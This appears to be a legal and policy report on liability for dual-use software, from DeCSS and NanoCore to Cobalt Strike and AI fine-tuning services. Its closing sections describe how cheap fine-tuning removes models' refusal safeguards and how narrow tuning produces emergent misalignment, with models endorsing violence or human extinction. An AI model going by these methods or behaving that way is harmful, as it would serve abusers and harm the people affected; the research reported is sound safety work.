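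Free choice matters more as evidence of what the vendor knew. The gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, who sold to buyers, and each of them might have obeyed the law. Each independent decision in between makes it harder to say that the manufacturer meant a particular crime to happen. The same is true of a published script that thousands of strangers download. The vendor in the kettle example could not have intended the fake reviews, because the marketing firm hadn't yet decided to write them when the vendor released its kit.

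That suggests asking when the customer made the choice, because a choice can break the chain of causation only if it comes after the vendor's contribution. On the plaintiffs' account, the Chinese Communist Party had outlawed Falun Gong, begun the violence and explained what it wanted the system for before Cisco designed anything, so Cisco was designing for a persecution already under way. When a vendor provides a continuing service, the customer's choice can come after some of the vendor's contributions and before others. Unit 8200 decided to store the calls after Microsoft first provided the cloud service, but Microsoft kept providing it afterwards, so the defence that the customer's choice broke the chain gets weaker once Microsoft learns of that choice.

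Vendors sometimes add that a competitor would have made the sale. This may well be true of the Golden Shield, since the party invited several companies to bid. The reported plan to move the phone calls to Amazon also shows how quickly a customer can find a replacement. The argument affects how much good a refusal would do, but it is a poor excuse for taking the work, because every bidder could say the same, and then none would be responsible for a system that the party needed one of them to build.

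## Authors sued or prosecuted over their code: DeCSS, NanoCore and Tornado Cash

Cisco and Microsoft had contracts with the governments that used their technology. A person who writes a program and posts it online often has no contract with its users and little money, so victims gain little by suing. Film studios and federal prosecutors have taken such people to court anyway. Eric Corley posted a program for decrypting DVDs, Taylor Huddleston sold a remote-access program, and Roman Storm helped create a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody accused any of them of personally pirating a film, breaking into a computer or stealing cryptocurrency.

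### DeCSS and the ban on circumvention tools

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). A disc would play only on a device with a secret key, and the studios licensed keys to manufacturers who promised to keep them confidential. No licensed player worked on the Linux operating system. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, which decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file that anyone could copy. He was apparently trying to make a player for Linux.

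Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. That November he wrote about DeCSS on the magazine's website, attached the program, and linked to other sites that offered it. He later said that his readers expected to see the evidence. Hundreds of sites were posting DeCSS by then, and many ignored the studios' letters. Eight studios sued in January 2000.

They relied on Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, part of the same 1998 law that created the safe harbour Cox had lost. It forbids people to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, and separately forbids them to offer others the means of breaking it. The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the decision of the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, sets out the rule for tools. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

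1. Its maker designed or produced it primarily to get around the lock.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from getting around the lock.
3. The person offering it markets it for getting around the lock, or knows that an associate is doing so.

This is much stricter than the Betamax rule, which protects a product merely capable of substantial lawful use. A program can fail the second test if its lawful uses are commercially minor, and it can fail the first or third even if it has many lawful uses. The studios didn't have to show that anyone had used DeCSS to pirate a film. A defendant also couldn't avoid the ban by bundling the tool with something useful, because Congress expressly covered any "component, or part thereof". Copyright's ordinary rules contain no such phrase, which is why NVIDIA and the authors suing it are arguing over how much of a toolkit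 to examine.

Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over the trial, found that DeCSS clearly met the first test. He considered the plan for a Linux player irrelevant because the program defeated CSS whatever Johansen meant to do afterwards. The appeals court added in a footnote that Corley could have lost even if he had proved that DeCSS was primarily for playing discs, because he had marketed it for copying them, although he charged nothing for it. Under the third test, then, what someone writes when posting a free tool can be enough to make them liable.

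Kaplan also held that it made no difference whether DeCSS helped people make fair use of films. Congress had written exceptions for encryption research and for making programs work together, but he found that none applied to Corley.

If an AI vendor published a script that stripped the encryption from e-books so that customers could train models on them, the vendor could be liable under Section 1201 even if a court later decided that the training was fair use. NVIDIA's scripts, by contrast, allegedly downloaded books that someone else had already turned into plain text.

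### Code as speech

Corley's main defence was that DeCSS was speech and that the First Amendment protected his right to publish it. The appeals court agreed that it was speech. The judges reasoned that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that programmers share ideas in code much as musicians do in notes. Congress therefore can't restrict the publication of code without a constitutional justification.

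But a recipe does nothing until somebody understands it and cooks, whereas DeCSS would decrypt a film for anyone who clicked, even if they understood none of the code. The court concluded that code has an expressive part and a functional part, and that Section 1201 was aimed only at the function. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

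That conclusion allowed them to apply a fairly lenient constitutional test. The restriction had to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Preventing unauthorised access to films was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested a narrower way to stop a decryption program from spreading instantly around the world. The court upheld the order against him in November 2001.

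Kaplan had also considered whether the user's free choice breaks the chain of causation between publisher and harm. He accepted that code does nothing until someone runs it. But once a program that defeats an access control is available, he wrote, the only rational assumption is that people will use it, and each of them can pass on perfect copies. That reasoning is persuasive for a program like DeCSS, which only decrypted. Applied to general software, it would hold too many publishers responsible, since somebody will eventually misuse any popular program. Congress limited that risk by writing the three tests.

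Whether Corley could link to DeCSS was a harder question. After a preliminary order made him take the program down, he kept linking to other copies and called this "electronic civil disobedience". Kaplan worried that a broad ban would make people afraid to link to any site that might contain something illegal, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was unlawful to offer, and kept the link in order to spread it. Corley met all three conditions. The appeals court upheld the ban on linking without deciding whether the Constitution requires a test that strict, but it rejected Corley's argument that the studios had to prove an intent to cause harm.

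The order could not undo the release, and DeCSS remained widely available. Kaplan hoped instead to discourage other people from publishing similar tools.

The appeals judges noted in another footnote that experimental programs could already turn English descriptions into working code, and they expected computers to become increasingly able to carry out instructions written for people. AI coding agents now do this routinely. If a page of plain English telling an agent how to decrypt a disc works as quickly as DeCSS did, it becomes difficult to distinguish a recipe from a program. A court following *Corley* could treat the page as functional, but it would then be restricting text that any reader can understand, which the judges in 2001 regarded as fully protected.

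### NanoCore and its buyers

Remote administration tools let someone control a computer from a distance. IT departments use them to repair employees' laptops, and intruders use them to spy. Huddleston, a programmer from Hot Springs, Arkansas, announced one called NanoCore in January 2013 and sold it for $25. It could record keystrokes, collect stored passwords, switch on a webcam and show what was on the screen.

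After Huddleston's arrest, The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* pointed out that several of these functions also exist in commercial products such as GoToMyPC. Security experts who had examined NanoCore were sceptical of his claim that he had meant it for lawful use, but told the reporter that nothing in the code disproved it. Prosecutors, who charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions, therefore had to find evidence of his intent outside the software's design.

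Much of it came from where he sold the program. Prosecutors mentioned HackForums eight times in the indictment. The site had sections on computer games and ordinary programming, and Huddleston said he had announced NanoCore there because its members had helped him learn to code. But it also had busy boards where beginners asked how to spread malware, and members called the computers they had infected "slaves". The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2018) reported that Huddleston had marketed NanoCore nowhere else. Huddleston said he hoped to sell to school IT departments, but a seller would not expect to find many of them on HackForums.

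His second product, Net Seal, was a licensing system that other developers used to take payments and prevent piracy. One of them was Zachary Shames, a college student who sold a program called Limitless for secretly recording keystrokes. According to the indictment, quoted by Krebs on Security (2017), Shames made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, and the two distributed Limitless to over 3,000 people, who used it on more than 16,000 computers. Krebs argued that Huddleston also learned from Net Seal who his NanoCore customers were, since many of them used it to protect their own hacking tools.

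In his defence, Huddleston took some steps against misuse. He told buyers that he did not permit illegal use, and he used Net Seal to disable the copies of people he caught hacking. When customers posted tutorials on infecting computers, he altered NanoCore to display each user's licence number so that he could identify them and cut them off. He eventually removed the functions for stealing passwords and logging keystrokes, and buyers complained. Some retaliated by sending him fraudulent payments, and others distributed pirated copies that he could not disable.

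A responsible vendor might take these precautions, and they might have persuaded a jury, but they are difficult to reconcile with the evidence prosecutors later produced. According to Krebs on Security (2018), that evidence included Skype logs in which Huddleston routinely helped buyers work out how to use his tools to secretly compromise computers. Huddleston had earlier told The Daily Beast that he suspected the FBI had searched his computer for such messages and found none.

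He pleaded guilty in July 2017, admitting that he had acted "with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions". That is an admission of intent, which goes beyond knowing that some buyers were criminals. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018).

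Remote tools such as TeamViewer are also used in malware campaigns, and Huddleston complained that the FBI didn't raid the companies that made them. As far as the reports show, the difference was that TeamViewer's makers did not sell it mainly to people on a hacking forum, and nobody had accused them of coaching intruders. Huddleston looks more like Direct Sales, the mail-order drug wholesaler that courted a doctor buying absurd amounts of morphine, than like a gun maker supplying independent distributors.

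Colton Grubbs pleaded guilty in a similar case in July 2018. He had sold a $40 program called LuminosityLink, also on HackForums, to more than 8,600 customers. He had recruited people to answer questions on Skype from buyers who wanted to get into victims' computers undetected, and he admitted knowingly helping customers break in. Krebs wrote that selling remote-access tools is legal in the United States, but that prosecutors tend to treat them as malware when the seller advertises them for hacking and helps customers hide them from antivirus software.

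Both men pleaded guilty, so no appeals court ruled on how much of this evidence would have been enough. It is unclear whether selling on HackForums would have been enough to convict Huddleston without the Skype logs and Shames's payments. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital-rights group EFF, told Krebs before the plea that there was no precise set of facts that turned lawful selling into a conspiracy. He did not think prosecutors were claiming that selling a remote-access tool was illegal in itself.

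### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Anyone can see payments on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency ledger, so an employer who pays a salary there can see what the employee spends it on. Tornado Cash hid the connection between payments. Users deposited a fixed amount into a shared pool, and each kept a secret code. A user could later prove, without revealing the code, that one of the deposits was theirs, and withdraw the same amount to a new address. Observers could see money enter and leave the pool but could not tell which deposit matched which withdrawal.

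This was also useful to thieves. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The pools were smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run automatically. The developers had given up the ability to change the main pools, so they could not have shut them down even if the Treasury had ordered them to.

Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Treasury*. The sanctions law let the government block foreign "property", so the case depended on whether the pools were property. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that unchangeable smart contracts are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them, and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025,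 according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

The ruling concerned the meaning of one word in a sanctions statute. It did not give the developers immunity for their own conduct, and it left open how to treat programs that their developers can still change. Vendors can still change their own copies of most AI tooling, but copies that customers have already downloaded are more like the pools, which their developers could no longer change.

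### The partial verdict against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), the trial raised the question of whether the creators of privacy software can be criminally liable for how others use it.

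On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted him on the third charge and could not agree on the other two. The prosecution's case was about what he knew, though the name of the offence makes it sound like a missing permit. In the Justice Department's *Founder of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, prosecutors said he had knowingly run a business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, some of it for North Korean hackers. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know which of his actions persuaded this one.

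Storm then asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. A judge ruling on such a motion decides whether the prosecution's evidence, taken at its strongest, was legally sufficient for a conviction. DL News reported that many of Failla's questions at the April 2026 hearing were about whether merely keeping Tornado Cash running, or releasing software updates, could be criminal, though she warned the lawyers not to read too much into them.

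Those questions concern the part of the service that the developers still controlled. The pools would have kept working without them, but most people don't operate smart contracts by hand, and the team maintained a website that made the pools easy to use. The prosecution's argument is strongest on the website, because each month Storm could choose whether to keep helping people use the pools, and he allegedly knew that many of them were criminals. Storm's supporters answer that the site was only a user interface (UI), through which the developers never held anyone's money. Amanda Tuminelli, director of the DeFi Education Fund, a non-profit that supports him, complained to Protos about prosecutors' "misrepresentations about how a UI functions". One prosecutor also caused controversy by implying that people whose own money had mixed with criminal money might be liable too.

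By late August Failla had still not ruled on the motion. She moved the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027 because the motion was pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm also faces up to five years in prison on the charge the jury convicted him of, unless Failla overturns that verdict.

In April 2025, while the case was going on, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memo to stop targeting mixing services for the acts of their users. Prosecutors kept the case against Storm but dropped the part of the third charge about failing to register, leaving the part about knowingly moving criminal money. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime.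 He added that the department would not bring new charges like the one Storm was convicted on against developers of truly decentralised software who have no control over users' money. The planned retrial covers two different charges, so prosecutors can say they are following the policy. Developers have less reason to rely on it, since another administration could withdraw it.

A statute would be more dependable. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency markets bill, by 294 votes to 134. The bill would keep developers who don't control users' funds from being treated as money transmitters. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced another bill to protect developers from prosecution. Both bills came out of disputes over cryptocurrency, and they would probably do little for someone who writes a remote-access tool or a fine-tuning recipe.

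### Whether such cases deter lawful publishing

The DeFi Education Fund told Failla that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse, Crypto Valley Journal reported. That is an exaggeration, because prosecutors had to prove that Storm joined a conspiracy and knew where the money came from, and neither is true of most developers whose code is misused.

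James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, made a more careful version of the argument to The Daily Beast in 2017. He said that prosecutors may have no plans to charge large companies, but their power to do so can still have a chilling effect "because you never know for sure". The Daily Beast expected the effect to be strongest on independent programmers without easy access to lawyers. Grimmelmann also suspected that the government prosecutes authors partly because it can find them, while the criminals who use their programs are anonymous. He still expected criminal liability for dual-use software, which has both lawful and harmful uses, to require fairly clear intent to promote the criminal use, and Huddleston's plea is consistent with that.

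Nobody can count the programs that people decided not to publish, so the size of the effect is unknown. Unclear law probably deters more programmers than strict law does. Section 1201 is severe, but a programmer can usually tell from its three tests whether a tool meets them. Storm's case leaves programmers unsure whether fixing a bug in a privacy tool is a crime when thieves are known to use it.

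If routine maintenance counts as helping, an author is safer abandoning a program than maintaining it. Ordinary users would then lose security fixes, and victims would lose the chance that the author adds checks to make the tool harder to abuse. Huddleston could cut off hackers only because he kept running a licensing system. A better rule would ignore updates that serve every user alike and count those an author makes for people known to be criminals, such as a change that helps stolen money get past a filter. Prosecutors would then have to prove what a particular update was for, which is harder than proving that the author kept working on the program.

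Even that rule would be uncomfortable for security testers who write and publish programs for breaking into computers, because an improvement that helps a tester get past a company's defences also helps a criminal do so.

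## Security-testing tools: SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers need much the same programs as the criminals. Programmers have argued since the early 1990s about whether to publish such programs. SATAN and Metasploit were free for anyone to download. The owner of Cobalt Strike sells it only to screened buyers, but criminals got hold of it anyway.

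### SATAN and the alarm of 1995

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, to examine computers over a network and list their known weaknesses, such as badly protected shared files, without breaking into them. Farmer had earlier written COPS, which *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) calls a very early vulnerability scanner, if not the first. Administrators ran COPS on machines they already controlled. SATAN caused alarm because anyone could point it at a stranger's network.

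On the day of SATAN's release, The Independent warned that it would give malicious hackers enormous power, and repeated an industry newspaper's comparison of the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

Venema and Farmer reasoned that computers were becoming more dependent on networks and more vulnerable through them. They also staged the release, following a plan in *Satan-where to find it* (Venema and Farmer, 1995). Selected experts received the program on 24 February and selected major sites on 15 March. The public got the documentation on 15 March and the program on 5 April, so administrators had three weeks to read about what SATAN did before strangers could run it against them. Other programmers added that intruders already had their own scanners.

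The predicted wave of break-ins did not come. A team at a US government laboratory quickly released a free program that warned administrators when someone was scanning their systems with SATAN. Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Venema later told Computable, a Dutch trade paper, that half the visitors to SATAN's web pages asked whether it ran on a PC or a Mac, which he took as a sign that they were laymen. SATAN needed a Unix machine, so many of them could not have used it.

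The benefit was also smaller than its supporters had hoped. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and concluded that an intruder could probably break into more than 60% of them, even though administrators had been able to run the same checks for over a year and a half.

### Metasploit and the case for open release

SATAN reported apparent security flaws in computers, and Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, could exploit them. Metasploit is a collection of exploits, pieces of code that each use a particular flaw to take control of a computer, in a common framework that makes them reliable and interchangeable. Similar commercial products cost thousands of dollars.

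Moore and his supporters argued that a working exploit can show an administrator things a scanner can't, such as whether a repair has worked. It can also convince a manager who thinks the danger is theoretical. They also argued that because criminals trade exploits privately, keeping the code from the public mostly hurts defenders. Software makers find it harder to put off repairing a flaw that anyone can demonstrate. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and has kept the basic version free while selling an extended one.

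The evidence for the last argument is fairly good, though it concerns information about flaws more than working code. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The evidence on exploit code is harder to interpret. In 2018 the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, which analyse data on software flaws, reported that criminals were about seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if somebody had published code for it. Publication does not cause all of that gap. People write exploits for flaws in widely used software, which criminals would attack anyway, and sometimes they publish the code because attacks have begun.

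Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) shows that Metasploit is still widely used. The security company searches the internet for servers that people use to control machines they have broken into with security-testing tools. Metasploit accounted for more than 10% of the servers it found in 2025, second only to Cobalt Strike. But the company thinks people have used most of these tools for both lawful and malicious purposes, and its count does not separate the two. Such data also doesn't record whether a test led a hospital to fix its network, so harm is much easier to count than benefit.

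Timing probably matters more than the overall balance. Code published before a fix exists helps attackers exploit a flaw that administrators cannot yet repair. Once a fix is available, the same code lets careful administrators test it but puts those who are slow to install it in more danger. Neither study measures how many administrators are slow, and Farmer's survey suggests there are many.

### Cobalt Strike and its screened buyers

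Cobalt Strike, first developed in 2012, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised machine and takes instructions from a server the tester controls. Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023).

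Criminals used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, meaning copies with the licence checks disabled. Britain's National Crime Agency says these became popular in the mid-2010s. It says criminals needed little skill or money because the legal version comes with many tools, free training guides and videos. Fortra had screened its buyers, but anyone could learn from its guides.

Ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, used these copies heavily. Microsoft linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, though the intruders may not have used Cobalt Strike in every attack. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

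On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings, an order against the servers and web domains used in the attacks. The plaintiffs did not know who the criminals were, but the order let them go to the internet providers that hosted the servers. Their case rested partly on copyright claims, because the criminals were copying and altering Microsoft's and Fortra's code.

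Police joined the effort in the last week of June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which had taken two and a half years to prepare. They and their partners flagged 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. But a criminal whose server goes offline still has the software and can rent another server.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported in early 2025 that Fortra was observing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. The three partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time from detecting an unauthorised copy to taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the domains were generally under US jurisdiction, so the seizures did not reach criminals who registered theirs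 elsewhere.

Recorded Future's newer figures are less impressive. Cobalt Strike made up more than half of the servers the company found in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributes the fall partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike servers and partly to its own decision to track more tools. Both companies may be right. Fortra counted only unauthorised copies, starting in 2023, while Recorded Future also counted lawful tests and started its comparison in 2024, when much of the fall may already have happened. Fortra also has an interest in a good result, and it did not publish the counts behind its percentage.

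Some attackers changed tools. A Fortra executive told ITPro that the company had expected attackers to change tactics, for example by moving to less popular tools, and that they had. Between 2024 and 2025, the rival tool RedGuard grew from about 2% to 5% of the servers Recorded Future found, and Supershell grew from under 0.5% to more than 2%. Most of the top twenty tools are at least partly open source, so nobody screens their users. Brute Ratel C4, a closed commercial tool like Cobalt Strike, also leaked.

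Screening also depends on the vendor's own security. Zorz (2026) reported in *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident* that Fortra took its download server offline on 30 November 2026 after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". A week later, Fortra cancelled every customer's licence key and began issuing new ones, along with a version of the program that rejects the old keys. Harrison (2026), writing for Fortra in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, said the company believed the intrusion had not affected customer information or the download packages. But Martin (2026) noted in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* that Fortra had not disclosed whether the intruders obtained licensing material, or why it had cancelled all the keys. Copies already in use will keep working until their old licences expire,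 so Fortra cannot immediately disable even its paying customers' copies.

### What screening buyers achieved

Fortra checked who its buyers were and why they wanted Cobalt Strike before selling it to them. This screening kept criminals from simply placing an order, and it distinguished Fortra from sellers such as Taylor Huddleston, who sold NanoCore on a hacking forum. It also made the court order easier to obtain, because every lawful user had a licence, so any copy without one infringed Fortra's copyright, whatever its user was doing.

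Screening buyers could not keep Cobalt Strike secret, because a single leaked copy was enough to spread it. Screening also checks customers only at the time of sale, and an employee of a testing firm may steal the program a year later. Fortra has not published how many buyers it turns away, so outsiders cannot tell how much crime the checks prevented directly. Unauthorised copies declined only after the takedowns began, about a decade after the product went on sale, which suggests that pursuing stolen copies did more than screening to reduce them.

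### Where the law draws the line

Most countries that punish the supply of hacking tools follow the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 covers supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the supplier intends that somebody use them for it. It exempts authorised testing.

Germany implemented the treaty in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data illegally by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit that crime. Security professionals feared that the word "purpose" would cover their ordinary tools. A manager at a testing firm, a Berlin professor and a Linux user challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. The professor offered scanning programs on his website for students and anyone else to download, and he had heard that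 a few students misused them.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to hear the complaints because, properly read, the law did not threaten any of the three complainants. It held that a program does not have a criminal purpose just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have written or modified it intending it to be used for crime, and must have shown that intention outwardly. The program's design could show this intention, as could a sales policy and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use, much as courting former Napster users counted against StreamCast in *Grokster*.

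The offence therefore did not cover dual-use tools, whatever the professor knew about his students. The manager also used programs from dubious hacker forums, and the judges accepted that criminals had probably written these to commit crimes. He still committed no offence, because he used them only on the networks of clients who had agreed to the test.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program has no purpose apart from the situation in which somebody uses it. The judges partly avoided this objection by looking at the developer's intention, but left the details to the criminal courts. A text drafted for a Bundestag commission (2013) still referred to uncertainty among security firms and universities, and recommended that lawmakers review the offences.

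Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, depends less on the nature of the program. It is an offence to supply a program intending it to be used for computer crime, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The fact that a tool is general-purpose is therefore no defence by itself. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a program is sold through legitimate channels and has many lawful users, which softens the rule. Even so, a British author who learns that most downloads go to criminals is at greater legal risk than a German one.

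In March 2021 a researcher used GitHub, the code-hosting site Microsoft owns, to post code exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email server. Microsoft had fixed the flaws days before, but criminals were exploiting them worldwide. GitHub took the code down, and security researchers accused it of protecting its parent company. After the dispute, GitHub adopted a policy in June that expressly allows people to post exploits and malware for research but forbids using the site in direct support of attacks, for example to deliver malware to victims. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict even dual-use code, for instance by making visitors log in to see it.

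| Rule | What decides the matter | A professor who posts a scanner, knowing a few students misuse it | A seller who advertises the same scanner to intruders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany's section 202c | The developer's criminal intention, shown in the program or its marketing | Lawful | Probably an offence if the seller developed or modified it for crime |
| UK section 3A | The supplier's intention, or belief that criminal use is likely | Probably lawful, since misuse by any one student is unlikely | An offence |
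| GitHub's policy | Whether the account directly supports attacks | Allowed | Forbidden once it supports actual attacks |

The German test gives an author the most certainty, because liability depends on the author's own choices. Under the British test, what users do can make an author liable after release, if the author learns of it and keeps supplying the program. That is fairer to victims, but it gives authors a reason to avoid learning how their programs are used.

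### How far the comparison fits AI tooling

A fine-tuning recipe or a data-download script spreads like a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. The vendor of an open-source recipe is in a weaker position than Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, because it cannot sue for infringement over copying that its licence permits.

Finding the copies would also be harder. Beacon has to contact a server, and investigators can scan the internet for such servers. A model tuned at home to write fake reviews contacts no such server, and investigators can't tell from the reviews which recipe produced them. The closest equivalent to a takedown would be the shopping site removing the reviews.

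A company that runs the tuning on its own computers can screen customers as Fortra does, and its customers never receive a copy of the software that they could crack. Criminals can still steal a customer's account, but the company can close it that day. The company loses that control if it lets customers download the tuned weights. Screening may be harder for an AI company, because Fortra sells an expensive product to a small profession whose members can prove where they work, while an AI company may have a hundred thousand customers paying a few dollars each, many of them students or hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them.

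The argument for open publication applies least well to AI tooling. Metasploit's defenders could say that each exploit pointed to a particular flaw that somebody could then repair. The same argument holds for programs that test AI models for weaknesses, since a model's developer can use the results. But a shopper's trust in a well-written review is not a flaw anyone can repair, so the vendor of the kettle-review kit has to defend publishing it by its ordinary uses, such as sorting complaints about leaking lids.

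## Fine-tuning as a service: OpenAI, Microsoft and Thinking Machines

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can check more than its customers' identities, because it receives their training data, does the training and usually runs the finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft have described their checks at these stages. Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service tunes open-weight models, lets customers download the tuned models and relies more on its terms.

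### Who supplies what

OpenAI's customers pick a base model and upload a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer they want. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. It trains the model on the file and keeps the weights, and the customer calls the new model by name over the internet. A furniture shop could upload 50 emails about late deliveries, each with a good reply, and get a model that writes in the shop's style. Microsoft runs a similar service for OpenAI models on Azure.

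Customers fine-tune a model that its developer has already trained to refuse requests such as writing malware. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, vendors don't repeat this expensive training after a customer's fine-tuning and implicitly assume that the model will still refuse such requests.

A model's refusals often don't survive fine-tuning. The process adjusts the weights to make the customer's example answers more likely, and it doesn't reward the model for keeping its other habits. If all 50 examples show the model complying, it may learn to comply. The habit of refusing also seems to be shallow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites research showing that refusal safeguards are concentrated in the first few words of an answer.

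### What Qi and colleagues measured in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful score.

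| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another public set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

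Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI was already screening uploaded data, but it did not block any of the researchers' harmful files.

The last two rows concern customers who meant no harm. Ordinary training weakened refusals unevenly, and malware and fraud were among the categories most affected. A school that tuned a model into a homework helper could have ended up with one that was more likely to write malware, and would have had no obvious reason to check.

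The researchers also tried mixing examples of refusals into the training data, which a vendor could do without the customer's help. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 100 harmful examples, this cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, but the original model's rate was below 2%.

These figures are now dated. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI listed GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026. The study doesn't measure how well newer models keep refusing harmful requests after tuning, or how well today's checks work. But it made the risk public, so a vendor could hardly claim now that it had no reason to expect tuning to weaken refusals.

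Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that removing safeguards was as easy and cheap in closed models as in open ones. It advised policymakers to focus less on that distinction and more on how people use models downstream. The brief was right about the training step, but a company that hosts a tuned model can still filter its output and close the customer's account. Meta cannot do either for a copy of Llama 2 on somebody's own machine.

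### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and others favoured wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

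When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared, so the code alone did not explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that bad examples strengthen a kind of character the model could already adopt. The paper reports a pattern of internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning and was shared by four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern during training reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced such answers up to 45.4% of the time. Other researchers favour different explanations, and the cause is still in dispute.

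To test how widely the effect varies, Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that can produce it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low score may not mean the model is safer, because the researchers suspect their tuning method barely reached most of its unusual internal structure. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so the differences between models are uncertain.

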